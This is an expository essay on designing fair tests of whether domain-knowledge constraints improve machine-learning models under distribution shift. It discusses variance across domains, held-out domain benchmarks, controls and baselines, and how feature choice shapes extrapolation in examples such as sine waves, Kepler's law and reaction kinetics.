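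Differences in noise make raw errors harder to compare. If one hospital's labels are less reliable, even a perfect model has a higher error there. V-REx treats this extra error the same way as poor learning, and Krueger and colleagues found that it performed badly on synthetic tasks where the noise differed between domains. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves that when the noise differs, minimising the largest mean squared error across domains can amount to learning the noisiest domain's pattern and ignoring the others. Where possible, one should subtract an estimate of each domain's lowest achievable error before computing the variance.

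Errors can vary across domains even when the noise and the relation between feature and label stay the same. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which one feature predicts the label by the same rule in every domain, but is uninformative more often in some domains than in others. Its error ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. The residuals also differ between domains, because their spread depends on the feature's value, so the residual test could reject the feature even though the rule has not changed. Comparing labels only among examples with the same feature value avoids this mistake.

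Equal errors across domains can also be uninformative. A rotation-equivariant architecture can guarantee the same error on rotated copies of the data, so zero variance across rotations confirms only that the equivariance was implemented correctly.

### How many domains and samples a test needs

In the invented example, the twin's variance is 3.4 times that of the constrained model. With four domains for each model, this difference is not significant, because a one-sided F-test for comparing two variances requires a ratio of at least 9.28 at the 5% level. With ten domains for each model, the required ratio would fall to 3.18, and the same difference would be significant.

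The F-test is only a rough guide here, because it assumes two independent samples from normal distributions. Both models are tested on the same four domains, and a domain that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so their errors are correlated (0.98 in the example). The Pitman-Morgan test accounts for this by checking whether the sum of the two models' errors in each domain correlates with their difference. It gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the F-test, but it still assumes normality, which can't be checked with four points. A permutation test that centres each model's errors and randomly swaps them within domains would avoid that assumption, but four domains allow only 16 arrangements, so its p-value could never fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is much clearer. The constrained model is worse by 6, 4, 6 and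 4 points, and a paired t-test on these differences gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.003.

Each domain also needs enough examples. With 400 per domain, an error rate of 11.5% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sampling alone would then produce a variance of about 2.5 across domains, twice what the constrained model shows. Tests of exact invariance are even more sensitive to sampling error. Kamath and colleagues started with three training domains in which practical IRM could find a useful stable predictor, then changed the underlying probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. When the invariance condition was enforced exactly, the method then learned to predict zero for every input. A usable test therefore needs some tolerance, which means it will also accept slightly unstable features.

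More examples cannot make up for having too few domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM with unlimited data from each domain. In its linear model, $d_e$ of the underlying features are unstable, meaning that their relation to the label changes between domains. With more than $d_e$ training domains, IRM finds the predictor that uses only stable features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies IRM's invariance condition and has a lower training error. For the non-linear case, the paper constructs a model that incurs almost no IRM penalty and matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different domain. The results extend to penalties on the variance of errors across domains.

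*A Constrained Bayesian Approach to Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) shows how an unstable feature can escape detection. Suppose that in each domain the label correlates with a different random direction among $d$ unstable inputs. The sum of the directions from all $m$ training domains is a feature that predicts the label about equally well in each of them, because it includes each domain's own direction. In a new domain, its correlation with the label is as likely to be reversed as preserved. When $m$ is much smaller than $d$, no statistical test can reliably detect the problem unless the number of examples per domain is at least on the order of $d/m$ times the noise variance. Features learned from data can require far more examples. However, Wang and colleagues cite work showing that for some other linear models the number of domains need only grow with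 the logarithm of $d$.

The domains must also differ in relevant ways. For example, ten hospitals with the same scanner provide little evidence about a different scanner. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that IRM depends on the accidental correlations varying between training domains while the useful relation stays fixed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, in synthetic experiments with 2,000 samples, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.84 as a measure of diversity between domains increased from 0 to 0.8.

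These results offer some support for using domain knowledge. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, four domains are too few if there are ten unstable features. If a constraint correctly ruled out seven of them, three would remain and four domains would be enough. The constraint would improve accuracy in a new domain only if it left the stable features intact.

### What a variance test can establish

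Together with the mean, the variance limits how bad the worst measured domain can be. *ProME* (2026) proves that for $K$ domains with mean error $\bar R$,

$$\max_e R_e\le\bar R+\sqrt{(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(R_e)}.$$

In the invented example, the limit is 13.4 for the constrained model and 10.1 for the twin, so the twin has the better guarantee despite its larger variance. The inequality covers only the domains that went into the calculation, and a new climate or hospital may match none of them. To extend the inequality to a different grouping of the data, *ProME* has to assume that the two groupings largely agree, and it adds a term for the mismatch.

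Lower variance across domains on held-out examples, after allowing for noise and sampling error, is good evidence that the constrained model is steadier across the domains measured. It does not show that the knowledge in the constraint made the model steadier, because losing useful information can have the same effect. For example, if half the labels are positive in every domain, a coin toss has an expected error of 50% in each, so its expected error has zero variance across domains. Lower variance also does not show that the model will be more accurate in a new domain. Showing that requires measuring its error and its twin's in a domain neither saw in training.

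## Testing on shifted samples, and the controls that make the test fair

A shifted-sample test measures error on data from conditions that the experimenter kept out of training. The result depends on how the experimenter chose those conditions, and on any differences between the constrained and unconstrained models other than the constraint itself.

### Designs for a shifted test

The most common design leaves one domain out. With data from five hospitals, researchers train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses this design in DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. WILDS, another well-known suite, usually fixes a single split. In its tissue dataset, the training images come from three hospitals, the images for choosing between models come from a fourth, and the test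 images come from a fifth. A fixed split makes results from different research groups comparable, but it tests only one shift.

If the domains differ in a measured quantity, such as rod length, researchers can train a model on one range and test it beyond that range. Holding out one domain does not always test extrapolation, because the held-out value may lie between the training values. One DomainBed dataset contains handwritten digits rotated by 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. Models trained in the ordinary way misclassified about 1% of digits when the held-out angle lay between two training angles, but 4.4% when it was 0° and 3.3% when it was 75°. The average error of about 2% therefore understates the error on angles outside the training range.

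A third option is to transform the test samples in a known way, for example by recolouring a pendulum's bob. Only one thing changes, so the cause of any extra error is clear. As in a variance test, though, a constraint that covers exactly this transformation passes automatically.

Finally, one can train in simulation and test on measurements. This is close to practical use, because simulated labels are easy to generate, but sensor noise, missing physics and much else change at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Testing only inside the simulation avoids this problem, but if the simulator and the constraint use the same equation, the constraint holds exactly in the test data, and the test can't show what happens when it is only approximately true.

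A model that does well under one shift may not do well under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) evaluated language models on seven OOD test sets. After controlling for in-distribution performance, it found no clear pattern in how success on one set related to success on another.

### Checking that the test set is outside the training data

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 leave-one-group-out tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Their models predicted a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. Each test left every material with a certain property out of training, such as those containing a given element or having a given crystal symmetry. The researchers scored the models by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing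 the test average. In one large database, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the leave-one-element-out tests, and boosted decision trees did so in 68%.

Most of these tests turned out to be interpolation. To check, Li and colleagues mapped the features of all the materials onto two dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together. They then estimated the density of training materials around each test material and counted that material as outside the training region if the density there was below a threshold.

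| Materials left out of training | Share outside the training region |
|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 24% |
| Containing oxygen | 87% |
| Containing hydrogen | 87% |
| Containing any element from the fifth period | 7% |
| Containing five or more elements | 8% |

For oxygen, $R^2$ was close to 0 outside the region and above 0.9 inside it. Earlier work had used the test on materials with five or more elements as evidence of an emergent ability in large models, but the error on that test was lower than the in-distribution error. Separating materials inside the region from those outside it also changes the conclusion about training data. More data reduced the error on materials with five or more elements, but in the hydrogen test, going from about $10^4$ to $10^6$ training materials raised the error roughly fivefold.

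The density check can't replace measuring the error. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained fifty copies of a radar image classifier and measured the share of the test data that looked in-distribution in each copy's features. This share correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the test sets, and the correlation there was weak (about 0.3).

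The check also depends on the features. For example, rescaling can bring the 1.5 m pendulum inside the training region, turning extrapolation into interpolation. I would therefore use the raw inputs to decide whether a test is hard, and the constrained features only to explain why a model passed it.

Li and colleagues see the same effect in chemistry. Their graph network and tree models describe each element by attributes such as electronegativity, so an element absent from training can still resemble elements in the training data. One-hot encoding gives each element its own input, and the input for an absent element is always zero in training, so the data can't determine the weight on that input. A language model given element names as text was more accurate than both tree models in-distribution, but it was the worst model in most leave-one-element-out tests. Li and colleagues suggest that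 it lacked information about which elements are similar. This is some evidence for building in chemical knowledge, although a language model differs from a tree model in many other ways.

### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

An unconstrained twin keeps us from crediting the knowledge with the effects of a larger network, extra labels or different code. Code alone can change accuracy. Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, tested a method that rescales each training domain's features by a learned number. Across four datasets, it was 1.61 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. A control that ran the same code with fixed numbers and no extra loss terms was 1.65 points less accurate, averaging their four dataset results, so the method made almost no difference compared with this closer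 twin.

The twin must also be able to pass the test. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) reports that replacing one-hot encoding with physical attributes of the elements significantly improved OOD performance, especially with small training sets. But a one-hot twin cannot succeed when the test uses an element absent from training. Beating it on that test would show that some shared description of the elements helps, but not that the description has to be chemically correct.

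A placebo constraint can show whether the domain knowledge is responsible for the gain. One could shuffle the table of attributes so that each element receives another element's values. If the shuffled table works as well as the real one, the chemistry is not the reason for the gain. For tissue images, random colour changes can serve a similar purpose. Gupta and Sethi made a related comparison by replacing the separate numbers for each domain with one shared number. The separate numbers performed 0.13 points worse on average, a difference within one point of zero according to a statistical test.

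Data augmentation can give the twin the same knowledge, for example by training it on rotated copies of the images. Without this control, we may credit an equivariant architecture with a gain that the knowledge would have produced anyway. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features, because it makes the model insensitive to whatever the transformation changes. They did not allow rotated copies in their rotated-digit test, since these would have revealed the shift during training. A constraint that encodes rotation also reveals the shift, so a fair comparison gives both models the knowledge.

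A simple linear baseline can show whether a test is too easy. PACS, a DomainBed dataset, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fitted a linear classifier to the features of a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The classifier reached 98.6% on PACS, the same as the best specialised method. Other simple models are worth including. In the hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen tests of Li and colleagues, a random forest came first or second, although it was the least accurate model in-distribution.

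A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters, and repeating training with different seeds helps us avoid mistaking luck for improvement. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, including the search for good settings, because luck can affect that search too. But more seeds do not provide more domains, so Gupta and Sethi counted their 16 runs per method on each dataset (four test domains with four seeds each) as four observations. Ordinary training did better than the full method on all four of their datasets, yet the exact test gave a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four units.

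Model selection must never use the test domain, whether to set the strength of a penalty, decide when to stop training or choose any other setting. On DomainBed's coloured digits, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy against 58.5% for ordinary training when settings were chosen using labels from the test domain. When they were chosen using only the training domains, IRM reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Settings can instead be chosen on a held-out training domain or, if the shift is along one variable, on the held-out outer edge of the training range.

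Pretraining can also expose a model to the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the standard protocol for not addressing pretrained weights, and *ERM++* (2023) reports that pretraining data are often more similar to the test domain than the training domains are. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale datasets may contain the supposedly unseen domains. At a minimum, the constrained model and its twin should start from the same weights.

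### DomainBed's result and where it stands

DomainBed mattered because it tuned every method equally. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) with eight methods designed to generalise to new domains. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings using the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 67.2%.

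Ordinary training also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Some earlier improvements may therefore have been measured against a weak baseline. The methods that ordinary training was compared with mostly infer the invariance from data, so the result is not direct evidence against building in established knowledge. Tests of such knowledge should still use an equally strong baseline.

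Later work supports the result for methods that align features, but not for every method. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison on five DomainBed datasets with CLIP models. CORAL reached 65.0% and ordinary training 65.5%, while CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state, reached 78.1%. They used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning all methods equally, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points. The pretrained model scored 71.5% with no further training, so ordinary training had made it worse. On images that pretraining had matched poorly to their labels, the best method reached 57.2%, compared with 75.8% for a model trained on all the domains.

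The 2026 evidence is mixed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat ordinary training overall. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video and sound, and describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal. That fits their sentiment task, where the best method led by about one point, but on motor faults the best method reached 78.2%, against 69.9% for ordinary training. The method that led by five points at recognising kitchen actions from video and sound came last on motor faults.

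A weak baseline can make a method appear to improve generalisation when it doesn't. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets with the pretrained network frozen. In a test on one held-out domain where all methods could adjust the whole network, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%.

### Reading the two errors together

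A test should report both the OOD error and the rise from in-distribution to OOD error. Write $G_{\text{in}}$ for the twin's in-distribution error minus the constrained model's, and $G_{\text{out}}$ for the same difference out of distribution. Then

$$\text{twin's rise}-\text{constrained model's rise}=G_{\text{out}}-G_{\text{in}}.$$

A model can therefore show a smaller rise in error under the shift just because it is worse in-distribution. If both gains are equal and positive, the constraint has improved the model in general, with no extra benefit under the shift. In Christou and colleagues' pendulum experiment with the simulator's accelerations, the in-distribution gain $G_{\text{in}}$ was 0.033 radians and the out-of-distribution gain $G_{\text{out}}$ was −0.001. The structured model's error rose more than its twin's, but only because it started lower.

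Error can also rise because the new domain is harder for any model. Training a reference model on the test domain helps to distinguish this from a failure to generalise. In Dong and colleagues' motor-fault test, such a model reached 99.9%, so inherently ambiguous signals don't explain why ordinary training reached only 69.9%.

On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If this always held, there would be little reason to accept a constraint that lowers in-distribution accuracy. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* found that some classifiers with lower in-distribution accuracy did better on tissue images from a new hospital. It also found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear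 for abstracts of scientific papers from a different period, but the correlation was mostly positive for hospital readmissions.

The same work gives an explanation for linear models. Adding an unstable feature lowers the in-distribution error but raises the OOD error if the feature's behaviour changes enough in the new domain. Digit colour had this effect in the earlier IRM example.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the positive correlation and the strong results of ordinary training arise because the benchmarks lack harmful shifts in accidental correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that pooling test examples can also produce the positive correlation, and find coherent subsets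 of common test sets in which it does not hold. If they are right, a constraint against accidental correlations may show no benefit on a standard benchmark because models that rely on those correlations lose no accuracy there.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image models with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy but markedly different OOD performance, although their OOD tests used new classes rather than new conditions for the same classes. This is a problem for model selection, because choosing settings by accuracy on the training domains is fair but can reject a model for ignoring an accidental feature. Holding out a whole training domain might avoid this, but in DomainBed it lowered the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 63.8%, mostly because of the coloured digits.

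### Splitting a prior into parts

Domain knowledge often enters a model as a bundle of assumptions, and a twin that lacks the whole bundle can't show which one helped. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, took such a bundle apart. A Hamiltonian neural network learns an energy function $H(q,p)$ of position $q$ and momentum $p$, and computes the motion from its slopes:

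$$\dot q=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \dot p=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

Its usual comparison is a neural ODE, which learns both rates of change directly. Hamiltonian networks often predict motion much better, and the common explanation was that they conserve energy. They also make the motion symplectic, which for a single pendulum means that a patch of starting states keeps its area as it moves through the $(q,p)$ plane. In addition, many versions build in second-order structure:

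$$\dot q=v,\qquad \dot v=A(q,v).$$

Here the network learns only the acceleration $A$, because the first equation is already known. Gruver and colleagues tested each property on simulated chains of pendulums and pendulums with springs, using forecasts 20 times as long as those in training.

At the same trajectory error, Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs violated the true energy by about the same amount, so energy conservation did not explain the advantage. A Hamiltonian network conserves only the energy it has learned, and small errors in the slopes of that learned energy can add up to a large error in its value.

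To isolate the symplectic property, they added it to a neural ODE as a penalty,

$$\left\|(J\,DF)^\top-J\,DF\right\|^2,$$

where $F$ is the learned vector of rates, $DF$ is its matrix of derivatives and $J=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\-I&0\end{pmatrix}$. The penalty is zero everywhere exactly when some energy function could have produced $F$. Even at the best strength its benefit was negligible, and in some systems the models that violated the property less made worse predictions.

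Second-order structure explained most of the gain. Adding it to a neural ODE brought the error much closer to that of a Hamiltonian network, and Hamiltonian networks without it did much worse. A gap remained for chains of pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the accelerations, but not for spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates.

For a single pendulum of unit mass, the other properties can add little. Once $\dot q=v$ is fixed, the symplectic condition reduces to $\partial A/\partial v=0$, so the acceleration can't depend on speed, which holds only without friction. On simulated robots with motors and contacts, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system tested, while neural ODEs with second-order structure did best. But a plain neural ODE beat both alternatives on a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

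Gruver and colleagues extended the forecast but did not change the system, so their results are more about longer predictions than new domains. The results still help explain the longer-rod experiment of Christou and colleagues. Both models in that experiment predicted acceleration, so both already had second-order structure, and the comparison tested only what energy conservation added.

### A test protocol

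1. Before training, state the knowledge, the shift it should help with and the smallest improvement that would matter.
2. Choose test domains with that shift. Use the raw inputs to check which samples lie outside the training region, and report those separately.
3. Build a twin with the same data, labels, starting weights, size and code. Add a placebo constraint, a twin with equivalent data augmentation and a simple linear baseline.
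4. Give every model the same tuning budget, and choose all settings without the test domain.
5. Confirm that the constraint is active by measuring how far each model violates it. In the code that Gupta and Sethi audited, one intended loss term was zero in every run because of a programming error.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new seeds. Average over seeds within each test domain, and treat the domains as the independent observations.
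7. Report in-distribution and OOD error for every model and domain, with a reference model trained on the test domain if labels are available.
8. If the constrained model wins, remove the parts of its prior one at a time.

The accuracy claim fails for the constraint and shift tested if the constrained model does not beat its twin by the stated margin on samples outside the training region, provided there are enough domains to detect that margin. If it beats the twin but the placebo does equally well, the knowledge did not produce the gain. If augmentation does equally well, the knowledge may be useful, but there is no evidence that it has to be built into the features.

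## Sine waves, planets and reactions: choosing features that fix how a model extrapolates

Sometimes a model has to predict outside the single range of inputs covered by its training data. With no other domains to compare, information about what stays the same has to come from outside those data. Aguilar and colleagues study this situation in small tasks where the correct law is known. They make the same argument for tissue images and DNA, but the small tasks show more clearly how the choice of features determines how a model extrapolates.

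### Two curves that agree on the training range

Their first example compares $\sin x$ with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

$$P_2(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

The sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $3\pi$, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. Both curves may therefore fit slightly noisy measurements taken between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ equally well, even though their values are very different further outside that range.

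Their Proposition 1, mentioned earlier, makes this precise. Suppose one of two known functions, $P_1$ or $P_2$, produced $n$ measurements on the training range, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\varepsilon_W$ be the root-mean-square difference between the functions on that range. A test $T$ is any rule that takes the data and names one of the two. Then

$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}}\Pr\nolimits_k[T=k]\ \le\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right),$$

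where $\Pr_k$ is the probability when $P_k$ is the true function and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the fraction is close to zero, the right-hand side is close to one half, so for at least one of the two functions the rule does little better than a coin toss.

To prove the bound, let $S$ be the distance between the lists of $n$ values that the two functions predict for a given set of inputs. The noise has the same distribution under both functions, so the best rule picks the list nearer to the data, and it is right with probability $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$. The average of $S^2$ is $n\varepsilon_W^2$, and $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$ is a concave function of $S^2$, so averaging over random inputs can't raise the success rate above the bound.

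For the sine and its polynomial, $\varepsilon_W$ is about 0.0016. With 128 measurements and noise of 0.1, no rule can be right more than 54% of the time for both curves, and reaching 95% would take at least 42,000 measurements. These limits apply to cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data to score a model fitted to the rest, and to picking the model with the lowest training loss.

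The bound matters only when the noise is large compared with $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon_W$. The sine experiment has no noise, so the proposition places no limit there, and one exact measurement at almost any point would separate the two curves. A network can still go wrong because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, and the architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns. This argument, rather than Proposition 1, applies to the noise-free experiments. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* notes that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the range of their training data without assumptions about the shift. *Predicting is not Understanding* similarly concludes that in-domain performance is not a sufficient guide for model selection without additional assumptions.

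### The sine experiment

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on 128 exact values of $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They divided the average absolute error by the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicts zero scores 100%. With $x$ as its input, the network had an error of 0.3% in-distribution and 155.9% out of distribution. With $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, the same architecture scored 0.3% in both ranges.

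The two features are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and $x$ and $x+2\pi$ give the same point. The training and test ranges each cover the circle once, so every test input has the same features as some input in the training range. The model therefore interpolates in its features even when it extrapolates in $x$.

The gain depends on the sine being the true function. In the paper, a sparse regression method called SINDy searched for a short formula made from powers of $x$ up to the ninth. On data from the Taylor polynomial, it recovered the formula and had no measurable error in either range. On data from the sine, its in-distribution error was also 0.0%, but its OOD error was above 9,999%. The in-distribution error therefore gave no indication of whether the polynomial assumption was right.

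Pretraining can also build in an assumption, in this case that the curve is periodic. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% without any special features. When its input came from the Taylor polynomial, it still forecast something close to a sine wave. The error of that forecast was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the data.

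### Power laws, planets and reactions

A second pair of functions, $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$, agrees exactly at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and roughly in between. At $x=10$ the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Taking logarithms turns each into a straight line, but with different features:

$$\log x^2=2\log x,\qquad \log 4^{x-1}=(x-1)\log 4.$$

Aguilar and colleagues trained on 150 noisy points between 1 and 2 and tested between 2 and 10. On data from $x^2$, linear regression of $\log y$ on $\log x$ had an OOD error of 3.2%, while the error for regression of $\log y$ on $x$ exceeded 9,999%. The second regression works as a placebo. Its in-distribution error was also higher (3.2% against 1.0%), so the training range did contain a clue that its features were wrong. On data from the exponential, regression on $\log x$ still gave a function close to $x^2$, with an error of 5.6% against $x^2$ and 99.8% against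 the true function.

Kepler's third law has the same structure. For a planet with orbital period $T$, an orbit of size $a$ and a star of mass $M$,

$$\log T=\tfrac32\log a-\tfrac12\log M+\text{constant}.$$

The training data were 1,881 planets outside the solar system with orbits smaller than 0.5 astronomical units (AU), half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The OOD test data were 481 planets with orbits between 0.5 and 20 AU. A network given $a$ and $M$ had an in-distribution error of 6.9% and an OOD error of 79.0%. Linear regression on $\log a$ and $\log M$ had an in-distribution error of 4.2% and an OOD error of 3.8%, and estimated the exponents as 1.493 and −0.493. The simplicity of linear regression does not alone explain its low OOD error, because linear regression on the raw inputs had an OOD error of 63.1%.

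These real planets may not test the law independently, because astronomers usually measure a planet's period and then calculate the size of its orbit from Kepler's law. Many entries may therefore satisfy the law by construction. The comparison is still informative about how the models extrapolate, but it has the same weakness as a test in a simulator that uses the constraint's own equation. Some scatter may also come from the catalogue if the study's data came from the NASA Exoplanet Archive's composite table, where one row can combine values from different sources, according to the archive's *About the Planetary Systems Composite Planet Data Table*.

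The chemical example is a simulated reaction between two substances with concentrations $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each concentration changes at the rate

$$\dot x_i=F-Bx_i-Rx_ix_j,$$

where $F$ is a constant inflow, $B$ sets the outflow and $R$ sets the speed of the reaction. The models learned this rate from concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, and the test extended the range to between 0 and 2. Given the features $1$, $x_i$ and $x_ix_j$, linear regression recovered $F$, $B$ and $R$ to machine precision and had an OOD error of 0.0%. A network with raw concentrations had an error of 24.4%. The knowledge did not have to enter through the features, though. SINDy started from raw concentrations, with products among the terms it could choose from, and it also found the equation.

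### Why the right features can fail with a network

The table gives the OOD error of three combinations on each task, in per cent.

| Task | Network, raw inputs | Network, right features | Linear regression, right features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 155.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Power law ($x^2$) | 85.1 | 83.3 | 3.2 |
| Kepler's law | 79.0 | 60.9 | 3.8 |
| Reaction kinetics | 24.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |

The right features fix the network's out-of-distribution failure only in the sine task. There the features are bounded and periodic, so their test values stay within the region the network trained on. Logarithms and products make the relation simpler, but the model still has to extrapolate it because their test values go beyond the training range. In the power-law task, $\log x$ runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in the test. In the kinetics task, the product $x_1x_2$ is at most 1.44 in training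 and reaches 4 in the test.

How a network extrapolates depends on its units. These networks use tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. Far from the training data, almost every unit has levelled off, so the prediction does too. Around a star like the Sun, a planet at 0.5 AU has a period of about 129 days and a planet at 20 AU has one of about 89 years, so a curve that flattens soon after 0.5 AU will be far too low at 20 AU. Linear regression continues in a straight line, which is correct here because taking logarithms makes the law linear.

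ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, behave differently. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the predictions of a very wide two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. Its experiments show the same for other depths and widths. Such a network extrapolates most curved functions poorly, but it can learn a linear function correctly everywhere if its training data cover every direction from the origin. A ReLU network might therefore do much better than a tanh network on the logarithms of Kepler's law, so the 60.9% in the table is evidence against only one kind of network.

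The same reasoning explains when features help a ReLU network. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks, which compute interactions between pairs of objects, to predict how bodies move under gravity. With masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. The researchers then added, for each pair of bodies $u$ and $v$, the feature

$$m_v\,\frac{\mathbf{x}_v-\mathbf{x}_u}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_u-\mathbf{x}_v\rVert^3},$$

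which is proportional to the acceleration that $v$ causes in $u$. The network then had only sums left to learn, and it extrapolated better. The benefit was much smaller in-distribution, where a network can approximate the curved part of the law from examples.

### Does a sine feature give away the answer?

One of the two features in the sine experiment is the label, so linear regression needs only to put a weight of 1 on $\sin x$ and 0 on $\cos x$. I think the experiment therefore shows that correct knowledge is enough, which nobody doubted, but shows almost nothing about whether a model can use incomplete knowledge.

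Aguilar and colleagues also tried a harder label, $\sin x\cos 2x$, with the features $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$ and $\cos 2x$. No weighted sum of these features equals the label, and linear regression had an OOD error of about 82%, while a network reached 2.5%. The network had to learn how to combine the features, but the label is still the product of two of them, so this is only a partial reply.

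A better reply comes from their experiment with a random table. They gave each of $P$ positions one of 256 labels at random and repeated the pattern along a sequence, with $P$ between 64 and 512. The training sequences contained four repetitions, and the test continued the pattern for two more. For position $t$ the features were

$$\left(\sin\frac{2\pi t}{P},\ \cos\frac{2\pi t}{P}\right),$$

which contain the period but nothing about the labels. The model had to learn the whole table from the data. In all twelve combinations of three architectures and four periods, the average OOD error was at most 0.2%, against 99.6% for guessing.

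The standard sinusoidal position encoding from language models is a good control in this experiment, because it also consists of sines and cosines but their frequencies are unrelated to $P$. With that encoding, the in-distribution error was 0.0% and the OOD error was between 97.9% and 99.4%, so the frequencies mattered and using sine waves was not enough. When the networks could learn four frequencies themselves, they again fitted the training range perfectly, but their average OOD error ranged from 7.4% to 99.6% depending on the architecture and the period.

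This reply has limits, because four exact repetitions are enough for a person, or a standard test for periodicity, to find $P$ in the training data. Prior knowledge was therefore convenient here but not essential. One architecture, S4D, even managed without any position feature at $P=512$ when its internal state was small. Kepler's law is a better example of prior knowledge, since Kepler published it in 1619, long before anyone had found a planet around another star. The model also still has to learn the law's exponents, because the logarithmic features supply only its form.

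### When the knowledge is slightly wrong or incomplete

To find out how exact the knowledge has to be, Aguilar and colleagues built a benchmark with $d$ periodic inputs, which together form a torus. The label is

$$0.65\cdot\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\sin\theta_j+0.35\prod_{j=1}^d\sin\theta_j.$$

The training data cover one period of every input, and the test data are shifted by a full period in every input. The correct features are the sine and cosine of each input. Errors here are root-mean-square errors in the units of the label.

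With two inputs, the correct features gave an OOD error of 0.008 and raw inputs gave 0.554. Features with a frequency 10% too low, $\sin 0.9x$ and $\cos 0.9x$, gave 0.258, which is much worse than the correct features but better than the 0.369 from always predicting the average. A model with these features repeats every 6.98 units instead of every 6.28, so after one period it is about 40° behind. The benchmark tests only one period ahead. After four or five periods the model would be half a cycle out, so the tolerable frequency error depends on how far the model needs to extrapolate.

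The in-distribution error showed when the frequency was too high, but not when it was too low. At 0.9 times the correct frequency, one training period covers only part of the circle, so each input still has its own features, and the in-distribution error was 0.004. At 1.1 times, the training period goes more than once around the circle, so some inputs share the same features, and the error rose to 0.071.

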